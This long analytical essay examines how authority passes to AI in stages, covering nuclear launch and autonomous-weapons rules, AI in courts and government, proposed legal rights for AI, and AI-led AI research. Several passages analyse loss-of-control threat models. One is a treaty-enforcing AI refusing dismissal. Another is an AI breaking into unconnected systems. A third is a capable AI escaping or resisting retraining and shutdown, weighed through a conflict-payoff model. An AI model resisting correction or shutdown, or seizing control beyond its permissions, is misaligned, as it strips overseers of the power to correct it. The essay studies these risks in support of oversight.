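An AI with no link to any missile could still play a large part in a nuclear launch. It might read the radar, judge whether an attack is real, rank the president's options and estimate how many minutes remain. A government could add these tasks years apart, each for a good reason, until a president with very little time could do little but agree. Whether to connect the AI to the missiles would still be a yes-or-no decision, but by then it might not determine whether they were launched. A sufficiently skilled AI might also break into equipment that nobody had connected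 it to, crossing a threshold without anyone having decided to let it.

### Promises that nobody can take back

Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, because otherwise they would be trapped in an arms race over robots, weapons of mass destruction and AI persuasion. Neither country can trust the other's future leaders to keep that promise, but both might trust suitably trained AIs and so let them enforce it.

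A treaty like this gets its value from being hard to cancel. Suppose that a country gains G from joining if its rival keeps the treaty, loses L if its rival breaks it, and gets nothing by staying out. If q is the chance that the rival breaks it, joining is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)·G > q·L, or in other words q < G/(G + L).

If the loss from betrayal would be 19 times the gain from cooperation, q has to be below 5 percent. Neither side could be that confident if the other's next leader could switch off the enforcement with a phone call. The two governments therefore can't start with a freely revocable version as a trial, because it wouldn't provide the security they want to test.

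One reply uses the same formula. Since 5 percent is not zero, a five-year notice period might make betrayal unlikely enough. Better still, the treaty could let the two governments dismiss the AI only together, which would bind them to each other without binding them both to the AI. They could also phase in enforcement, with the AI first counting missiles, then publishing violations, and only later gaining the power to disable weapons.

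However, joint dismissal works only if the AI accepts it. An enforcer strong enough to stop a superpower from breaking its word may also be strong enough to refuse dismissal. Giving it that strength is a trust-handoff, and its good behaviour while counting missiles is weak evidence of what it would do once it had that strength. Of the four arguments, this one gives the best reason to expect a single large decision that people can't usefully rehearse. But people may never face that decision, because two rivals would first have to trust an AI more than they trust each other.

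### A test for discreteness

Onni, the critic of Kokotajlo's terms, is probably right that no decision will ever feel like handing off trust. Trustees who let an AI pay the electricity bill will feel they are doing paperwork, and a general who approves a new drone will feel he is buying equipment. But people often sign things without feeling their importance, and the signature still takes effect. It is more useful to ask whether people could take the step in halves, whether they could reverse each half after seeing how it went, and whether an identifiable person has to approve the step before it happens.

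| Step | Could people halve it? | Could they reverse the halves? | Must someone say yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treasurer stops reading what she signs | Yes | Yes, while she still knows the suppliers | No |
| Trustees let an AI pay bills | Yes, by amount, subject or period | Yes, apart from money already spent | Yes |
| Officers come to rely on an AI's target lists | Yes | The habit, but not the strikes | No |
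| A government lets an AI launch nuclear missiles | The permission, but not a launch | Only until the first launch | Yes |
| Two governments give an AI the power to overrule them | Only the steps leading up to it | Perhaps not | Yes |

The last column shows which steps are discrete decisions, and the other two show how much depends on them. If someone has to approve a step that people can halve and reverse, it makes sense to try half of it first. If they can't halve or reverse it, they can't run a trial, so they need their evidence before they approve it. If nobody has to approve a step, a great deal of control can pass to AI, and people will find out only if they measure it.

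Small reversible steps can add up to a change that people can't reverse. By the time the charity's AI can spend £512,000, the last treasurer who knew the suppliers may have retired. So anyone who uses the test should apply it to the ten-year sequence as well as to this year's vote.

### Approving autonomous weapons

People can also change the answer in the last column by writing a rule. The US Department of Defense has done this for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins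 them for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second.

A weapon's software may improve every week, but under this rule the officials authorize fielding the weapon on a particular day. They can limit the approval to one kind of target or terrain. They can also withdraw the weapon if they regret approving it, but they can't undo the strikes it has carried out.

The directive includes a sensible remedy for slow drift. A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. Because the weapon is compared with the approved version rather than the previous one, small updates should trigger a review once they add up. A similar rule could have helped the charity's trustees. The rule does depend on someone continuing to compare the weapon with the approved version.

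Some weapons don't need the senior officials' approval, such as a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself under the supervision of a ship's crew. A human who had to authorise each shot would often be too late. Even for weapons that do need approval, nobody has to authorise every attack. The general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

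In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth warning that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to judge when to use force. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no new text seems to have been made public since. Annual reviews would help the rules keep up with the technology, but they would also let officials loosen the rules gradually.

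In April 2026 the US military approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a planned move from systems in which a human initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates it and humans monitor. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may also require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not directly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine concerns a possible future. Approving the doctrine was still a discrete decision, made by identifiable people on a particular day.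 But outsiders can object to such a decision only if they know about it, and the public did not learn of this one until a news agency reported it about two months later.

Congress may make the approvals harder to remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, but only Congress can change a statute. The bill would also require ways for humans to intervene in or stop an attack, records of how each system selected its targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. The value of the approvals would depend on what the officials know when they give them. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office responsible for much of this work by two-thirds.

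### Nuclear launch

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections or penalties. But it applied specifically to the use of nuclear weapons, the military act that is most clearly hard to divide into smaller steps.

Biden's White House had a broader rule for its own agencies. DiNapoli notes that the rule forbade them to use AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to the advice and analysis through which AI could gradually gain influence.

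Trump's June 2026 memorandum probably ended that rule. It rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI along with "associated guidance", which seems to include the rule. The public text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although Trump also ordered a classified annex that might. The new memorandum may have removed the most specific American rule for carrying out Biden's statement with Xi, but it did not withdraw the statement itself.

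Trump and Xi reached an understanding about human control of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, attribute the main account to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

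Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement but is much easier to satisfy. An officer who approves a target every minute without reading the file is "involved". In a war fought with thousands of cheap drones, a government might not count any single strike as "major". The 2024 statement covers a single decision, so it is clear what would break it, even if a foreign government would struggle to detect a violation.

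The Senate committee's bill takes the same approach as the 2024 statement. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed to ban in a separate bill. The committee's ban would keep the final decision with humans but let AI help prepare for it. This is a reasonable start because legislators can define a launch far more easily than they can define how much AI advice is too much.

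### One decision before launch, or many judgments?

With a conventional weapon, the important human decision may come hours before anything explodes. Wood (2026), a philosopher, argues that even when nobody can guide a weapon or call it off after launch, people can control it by limiting in advance where it goes, how long it operates and what it may attack.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander might therefore use it only at night, away from building sites and farms, and set it to switch itself off after an hour. She takes no part in the individual shots, but she has chosen the rules the weapon follows. Wood says that if she understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, it extends her will as a grenade extends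 a soldier's, even though no soldier can predict where each fragment will land.

This would be an unusually clear discrete decision, made by one person at one time, with a definite last chance to change her mind. By contrast, Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats human control as a long series of judgments by different people. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders test the weapon, train their units and set limits on its use. Operators guide, watch and stop the weapon, but they may have the least control of anyone, because they get tired, trust the machine too much and can't keep up with its speed. If this is right, control could weaken in several places at once, through a shorter test, a slightly larger area of operation and a confusing display, and investigators might never be able to identify one person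 who gave it up.

In both accounts, an operator ready to press the abort button provides little control, and the limits that commanders set are important. The accounts differ on how much a launch order can achieve. In Wood's account, a commander is in control if she is competent and knows the weapon's weaknesses. But some of those weaknesses come from data that engineers chose years earlier, and she can know about them only if somebody found them and told her. The account based on a series of judgments therefore seems to better describe how an army could lose control, while Wood's better shows who should have to give approval and what they should know first.

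Wood also assumes that commanders act in good faith, and warns against weapons that go on learning in the field. These conditions make it hard to extend the argument to more general AI. An order to destroy the armoured vehicles in one grid square within the next hour leaves the AI very little to decide, while an order to hold a whole front for the next month leaves it nearly the entire campaign. Both are discrete decisions, signed and dated. The date shows when authority passed to the AI, but how much passed depends on the limits in the order.

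Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets and leaves every strike to a human. Officers see the software's recommendation first, which influences their own judgment, and those who trust its judgment over their own will come to defer to it. An officer who approves such recommendations one by one may have less control than a commander who launches an unsupervised weapon within strict limits. Yet under the 2023 US directive, the weapon needs six approvals from senior officials, while the software seems to need none because the directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require the Pentagon to change its definition.

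## What happens when AI is given authority in courts and government?

The officers who approve an AI's targets answer to ministers, legislatures and courts. A handoff inside those institutions matters more than one inside an army or a shop, because they settle disputes about who holds authority, including authority over AI. Suppose a supermarket's directors decide that their AI ordering system has too much power and try to switch it off, but the supplier claims that the contract forbids it. A judge would have to settle the dispute, and if the judge were also an AI, the directors would need its permission to switch off the ordering system.

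In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished ordinary rules, such as speed limits, from rules about who may make, change and apply the law. AI can apply many ordinary rules without affecting people's right to take that work back. But whoever controls lawmaking and judging can also decide whether people have that right.

Albania's Constitutional Court ruled on a case of roughly this kind in October 2026. The prime minister had made an AI system called Diella a "minister" in his government, and 39 opposition lawmakers asked the court to annul the decrees behind the appointment, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The judges were human, but if a system like Diella had been among them, it would have been ruling on how much authority AI may hold.

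### A ladder of legal authority

The powers an AI might hold over legal decisions form a rough ladder, with the weakest at the top of this table.

| Rung | What the AI does | What humans still do | Does it need an explicit legal act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research aid | Finds cases and summarises files | Decide, and write the reasons | No, unless a rule forbids it |
| Recommendation | Proposes an outcome or drafts the ruling | Approve, change or reject it, and sign | Usually not |
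| Decision with appeal to a human | Issues rulings that take effect by themselves | Hear the appeals that people bring | Usually a statute |
| Final decision | Issues rulings that nobody can appeal | Change the law for later cases | Yes, and in many countries a constitutional amendment |
| Making rules and controlling enforcement | Writes the law and directs whatever carries it out | Only what the AI cooperates with | For the formal power, yes; for de facto control, perhaps not |

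Suppose a driver disputes a parking fine. At first the AI is a research aid that finds the bylaw, and a clerk decides. Later the AI drafts a letter upholding or cancelling the fine, and the clerk signs it. Then the AI sends the letters itself, and the clerk sees only the drivers who appeal. After that nobody hears appeals, and eventually the AI sets the fines and controls the wheel clamps.

Once the AI decides cases instead of recommending decisions, the clerk can no longer hold up a case by not signing. A wrong fine stands unless the driver notices the mistake, knows she can appeal and thinks it is worth the trouble. A driver who benefits from a mistake has no reason to appeal.

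Taking away the appeal is harder, because many constitutions protect it. Germany's Basic Law guarantees access to a court for anyone whose rights a public authority violates, and it gives judicial power to judges. Australia's constitution lets the High Court review the acts of federal officers, and Parliament can't remove that power by ordinary statute. In such countries, an AI could become the final judge only after a constitutional amendment, or after human judges ruled that the word "judge" can include a machine.

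Constitutions protect lawmaking and enforcement less well in practice. A parliament that passes AI-drafted bills without reading them still holds all its formal authority. Enforcement depends on equipment as well as law, so an AI that ran the payment system, the prison doors and the police drones could ignore a court even if it had no legal authority. Putting an AI in charge of these systems is a trust-handoff as well as a decision-handoff.

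### Statutes that let computers decide

The law that explicitly hands decisions to computers can be very short. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the secretary's control, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. The secretary can therefore legally decide thousands of cases that no human has seen. The clause keeps the secretary responsible for the decisions but doesn't require the secretary to know anything about the cases. The Migration Act 1958 contains a similar clause for the immigration minister, and another that lets the minister replace some computer decisions with ones that are better for the applicant.

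No such clause applied in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer entered details into a template, and the tax office's system produced a letter. According to the letter, a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle Mr Pintarich's debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process, and the officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how agencies now make decisions, sometimes with no human thought involved.

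On the majority's view, an AI's letters count as decisions only if Parliament provides for it, however many the AI sends. This protects the formal authority of officials, but it did not help Mr Pintarich, who had relied on the letter.

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an agency may issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgment. An agency may therefore let software calculate a tax bill from declared income, but not decide whether a restaurant is too noisy for its neighbours. The limit rules out most of the work for which an agency would want a very capable AI, so legislators will probably face pressure to relax it, which they could do by amending one sentence.

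Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A company could easily evade this rule by hiring someone to click "approve", since the decision would then not be fully automated. The rule also has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

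In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The ruling is unusual because it treated de facto control as legally important even though the bank kept the formal authority. The court didn't specify how much a bank must rely on the score to meet this test. A bank that rejects 98 percent of people with low scores presumably meets it, while one that rejects 60 percent might not.

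The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if judges use it to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and it treats similar tools for arbitration the same way. The developers of these tools will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. One of the Act's recitals states that the final decision in court must remain a human-driven activity. But recitals explain a law and aren't binding by themselves, and none of the Act's binding articles bans AI judges outright.

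### Authority that moved without a vote

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Previously, when a person's tax records didn't match the income they had declared, officials investigated, for example by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department's system divided the person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated that average as their actual income for each fortnight, unless they could prove otherwise.

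Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would count A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. The department had carried out about 20,000 reviews a year by the old method and now started as many as 20,000 a week.

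The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved the following year stated that no new legislation was necessary. Parliament therefore never voted on the most important change, which was to make recipients disprove a debt instead of requiring officials to prove it. Section 6A was already in force, but it allowed a computer to do only what the secretary could lawfully do.

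In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. Ministers had expected the scheme to save almost A$4.8 billion. The Royal Commission calculated that it had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

Recipients could appeal to humans, and some won. Tribunal members ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and the department neither challenged them in a higher court nor changed its method. Each successful appeal cancelled one debt while the system kept producing others. The right of appeal on the ladder's middle rung is therefore worth much less if the result doesn't bind the system. Robodebt's software used arithmetic no more complex than division, and people gave it so much influence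 to save money, against legal advice.

An arbitrator in Quebec handed his authority to an AI in a single case, apparently without anyone else knowing. He dismissed a C$1,225,000 claim for housing services because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline. His award cited an article that nobody could trace, four judgments that did not exist and a fifth that was real but irrelevant, according to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*. The AI had invented the article and the four judgments. Neither side had raised any of these sources, and the arbitrator's reasoning relied on no others, as Mondaq's *Delegating To AI* explains. On 22 April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court annulled the award, concluding that he had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role" of reviewing the result.

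The court did not object to AI as such. It decides whether to annul an award based on the nature of the breach and its effect on the proceedings and the outcome. In September, Quebec's courts also issued guidelines restricting judges' use of generative AI, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

The losing side caught the arbitrator because it looked up the cases he cited and could not find them. If the AI had cited real cases accurately, he could have read just as little of the draft without leaving any evidence. As models make fewer mistakes of this kind, courts will find it harder to tell whether an arbitrator agreed with a draft or never thought about it.

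### Judges who ignored the score

Some judges have moved in the opposite direction. For years, American courts have given judges risk scores, which use facts such as age and previous convictions to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. The scores are recommendations at most, and researchers have measured how judges respond to them.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) examines more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and created a presumption that low- and moderate-risk defendants should be released without paying bail. Judges at first changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over the next few years the judges returned to their old habits.

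Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found something similar in Virginia. In 2002 the state extended a risk score for nonviolent offenders to all its courts, aiming to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of prison. The scores led to shorter sentences for people rated low-risk and longer ones for people rated high-risk. But judges considered young defendants less to blame, so they continued to be lenient with them even though the score rated them as risky. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seem to have used the scores less over time.

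Both studies compare periods before and after a reform, so other changes could have affected the results. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids that problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score made little difference to the decisions overall. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy and estimated that following the algorithm automatically would have produced worse decisions than leaving them to the judge.

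These results count against any claim that people defer to machines a little more every year. Judges are under much less pressure than supermarkets or software companies because they have secure jobs and won't lose cases to a rival court if they are slow. They also have to give their own reasons for their decisions.

Judges still seem to respond to incentives, though. Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) found that a lenient recommendation did make Kentucky judges more lenient in borderline cases. This is probably because the recommendation gave them some protection from blame if a defendant they released went on to commit a crime. Judges may follow a tool only when it protects them in this way.

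The scores were also crude numbers calculated from a short list of facts, and they saved judges almost no work. A current AI model can read the whole file, answer a judge's questions and draft the judgment in her style. The risk-score studies are good evidence of how judges treat advice they find incomplete, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a draft they couldn't easily improve.

### Who signs the decision?

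Diella began as an AI assistant on Albania's website for public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it to parliament as a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that Albanian procurement has a long history of scandals, and that officials did not intend Diella to handle it alone. The Albanian Government's list of ministers gives Rama responsibility for establishing and running Diella.

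The Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a platform that processes procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court added that AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power. So a human official has to sign, and Diella can legally do no more than make recommendations.

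This limit may be less firm than it sounds, because the court did not rule on the merits. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court held that the decrees laid down no general rule for it to review and that the lawmakers had no standing to raise a dispute over powers. A judge who agreed with the result thought the court should have stopped at the first of those grounds. Two others dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image. A future government could argue that the court's remarks about AI were not necessary to its decision and so don't bind anyone.

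Albania's public broadcaster was still calling Diella a minister on 17 November, when Diella presented a new system of centralised procurement (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Prime Minister Rama had told the United Nations in September that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can answer for it (Zëri, 2026, *Rama*). These assurances concern formal authority, but de facto control depends on how often officials reject what Diella produces. Officials have a good reason not to, because overruling a system that the prime minister has called incorruptible may make them look corrupt.

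In 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates set up an office to use AI to track the effects of federal laws and suggest amendments. On 2 September 2026 it approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. The system links each new topic to earlier cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The system also monitors whether officials carry out the decisions.

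Ministers still make the decisions, and federal laws still need the approval of the president and of the council of the seven emirates' rulers. An Emirati AI expert stressed in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) that the technology would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. But the same system would supply the precedents, recommend the decision and report on its progress, so a minister who wanted to check its advice would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

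At the same September meeting, the cabinet approved a system "to issue decisions, within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) gives continuity and speed as the purpose but does not specify who signs the decisions. If a minister signs each one, the AI is still only recommending. But if the framework lets some decisions take effect unsigned, the cabinet made a discrete handoff of authority to AI when it approved the framework on 2 September.

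In April, the government also announced a plan to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for more autonomous execution and decision-making", according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council as Ministerial Council* (2026). The strategy that the cabinet approved on 25 November keeps the 50 percent target and aims to cut the time for developing strategies by at least half, as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports. Some of the regulatory tools were still under development in October, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026), so it's too early to judge how much they influence the law. But with this target, a department that keeps a slow human check may have to explain why it is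 behind schedule.

In the United States, the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI Arbitrator" in 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. All parties must opt in. The AI summarises the case and the parties correct the summary. A human arbitrator confirms how the AI should structure its analysis, then reviews the award it drafts and revises it if necessary (National Law Review, *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*, 2026). The human issues the final, binding award (Mondaq, *International Arbitration*), so the AI only makes recommendations.

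Early tests suggested that it would cut costs by 35 to 45 percent and time by 20 to 25 percent. Some of those savings must come from arbitrators reading and writing less. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er warned that the human must actively edit the AI's draft rather than passively endorse it. The association could show whether its arbitrators are doing this by publishing how often they change the outcome.

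Since March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) has also offered a simulator that gives one party a nonbinding AI decision before any case begins. The simulator might turn out to be quite powerful, even though it seems to give AI the least formal authority. If a builder learns from it that she would probably lose and settles on the terms it predicted, the AI has largely determined the result without an arbitrator ever signing an award.

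AI could also gain authority in arbitration without a statute, because arbitrators get most of their authority from the parties' agreement. Several arbitration institutions, including the American Arbitration Association, now tell arbitrators not to delegate their decisions to AI, according to Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration*. These guidelines reflect the New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing foreign awards, which lets a court refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. But two companies could agree in writing that an AI will decide, which would weaken that objection. Other objections would remain in some countries. French law on domestic arbitration, for instance, requires a human arbitrator. Elsewhere, the discrete handoff might be a contract clause, which thousands of smaller firms could accept without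 noticing if large firms put it in their standard terms.

### What would a statute change?

A hypothetical agency decides 200,000 applications for housing support a year. An AI recommends an outcome for each, and an officer approves or rejects it. For two years the officers approve 99.5 percent of the recommendations. Parliament then passes a statute that removes the officers and treats the AI's decisions as the agency's own.

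The officers had been overruling 1,000 recommendations a year, so the statute changes the outcome in one case out of 200. That doesn't reveal whether they were doing any good. Suppose that the AI gets 1 percent of cases wrong, which is 2,000 a year, and that when officers overruled it they corrected 700 mistakes and made 300 new ones. The number of wrong decisions before the statute was

2,000 − 700 + 300 = 1,600,

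and afterwards it is 2,000. A change that affects half a percent of cases has increased the errors by a quarter. If the officers had instead been right in only 400 of the 1,000 cases, removing them would have reduced the errors from 2,200 to 2,000. The approval rate is 99.5 percent either way. To find out which is true, the agency could plant some wrong recommendations and see how many its officers catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It should do this before Parliament votes.

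The statute makes a bigger difference when the AI makes the same mistake in many cases. Suppose a faulty update causes it to reject everyone who has moved house twice. Under the old arrangement, officers who noticed could refuse to sign, and the rejections would stop. An officer who approves almost everything might well not notice, but if there are forty officers, it may be enough for one of them to notice. Under the statute, the rejections continue until somebody appeals, wins and persuades the agency that her case is one of many. By then, the officers who could have taken the work back may no longer work there.

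A rejected applicant also loses some of her legal arguments. While officers were signing, she could have argued that her officer never really considered the application, as the losing side did in Quebec, and the 99.5 percent would have been useful evidence. In the EU, she could have relied on the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the AI's recommendation was already the decision. The statute makes the practice lawful, so she is left arguing that the AI got her case wrong. In return, Parliament may give her a new right, such as an appeal whose result binds the system.

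Most of the practical control over ordinary cases had therefore passed to the AI before anyone voted. The statute removed the officers' power to stop the process by doing nothing, and their duty to think about each case. But the two years before the statute may have been worse for applicants in one respect, because the officers' signatures made it look as though somebody was checking. A bill at least gives legislators a chance to ask how often the officers were right.

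### Legal rights for AI

An AI that decides housing applications exercises the agency's powers, much as a clerk does, but owns nothing itself. Giving the AI its own rights would require a separate legal act. Albania's Constitutional Court relied on this difference when it held that a program without legal capacity has no independent rights (quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026).

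Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to protect humans by giving sufficiently capable AIs a few such rights: to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Salib explains why in an interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. A company can now legally retrain or switch off its AI if it finds that the AI's aims differ somewhat from its own. A capable AI would therefore have a reason to escape or resist, and people who expected that would have a reason to act first. This may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

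Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade to discourage humans and AI from attacking each other. Humans might sell an AI some computing time, for example, in return for work on curing a cancer, and a court could enforce that bargain. Both sides would gain and could keep trading, whereas a war would end the trade for good. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

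For illustration, suppose that an AI gains g from each day of trade and that the chance of trade continuing from one day to the next is δ. Its expected gain from peace is

g/(1 − δ).

If g is 1 and δ is 0.99, peace is worth 100 to the AI, and it would attack only if it expected to gain more. Property rights matter because without them the company could take whatever the AI earned, and g would be close to zero.

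The main objection is that these rights might strengthen AIs until the argument no longer applied to them. Salib accepts that the simple model, in which the two sides either fight or leave each other alone, covers only AIs of intermediate strength, because a very weak AI is no threat and a very strong one has little to fear from a war. An AI with property could buy more computing power and pay people to lobby for it, which would improve its prospects in a conflict. It might also learn to make what it used to buy from humans. If g fell to 0.1, peace would be worth only 10. All of this could happen through lawful contracts, and the result would resemble the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

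Legislators would also find the rights hard to withdraw. The rights are meant to reassure AIs that nobody will seize their property, so a vote to abolish those rights might provoke the conflict they were supposed to prevent. AIs might also get something similar without any vote. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law could let software control a company that has no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, but a human director who always followed an AI's instructions would give it much the same control.

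Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on courts that both humans and AIs obey. If AIs owned property and were also the final judges, a person whose contract an AI had broken would have to ask another AI for compensation. A legislature that grants AIs property rights therefore has a strong reason to keep humans in charge of the courts.

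## Is handing AI research to AI one decision or many?

Giving AI the final say in a court usually requires legislators to pass a statute, but an AI company can let its own AI do research without asking anyone. Its managers can hand over a little more of the work each month, and the company will look to outsiders as if it has just bought better software.

Handing AI research to AI may affect people more than any other handoff, because its product is the next AI, and whoever shapes that AI's aims has some influence over every AI that follows. A hidden flaw in a hospital's diagnostic AI harms that hospital's patients, but one in an AI that helps train new models could spread to the models that later run hospitals, choose military targets and draft court judgments.

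The handoff may also come early, because AI companies know better than anyone how to use AI, and much of their research is programming, which AI does well and a computer can often check. Experts have disagreed about how much handing over AI research matters. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, warns of a "major strategic surprise" if research speeds up dramatically, but notes that others see AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

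### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervised. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction. Humans were still involved in every area that Anthropic measured.

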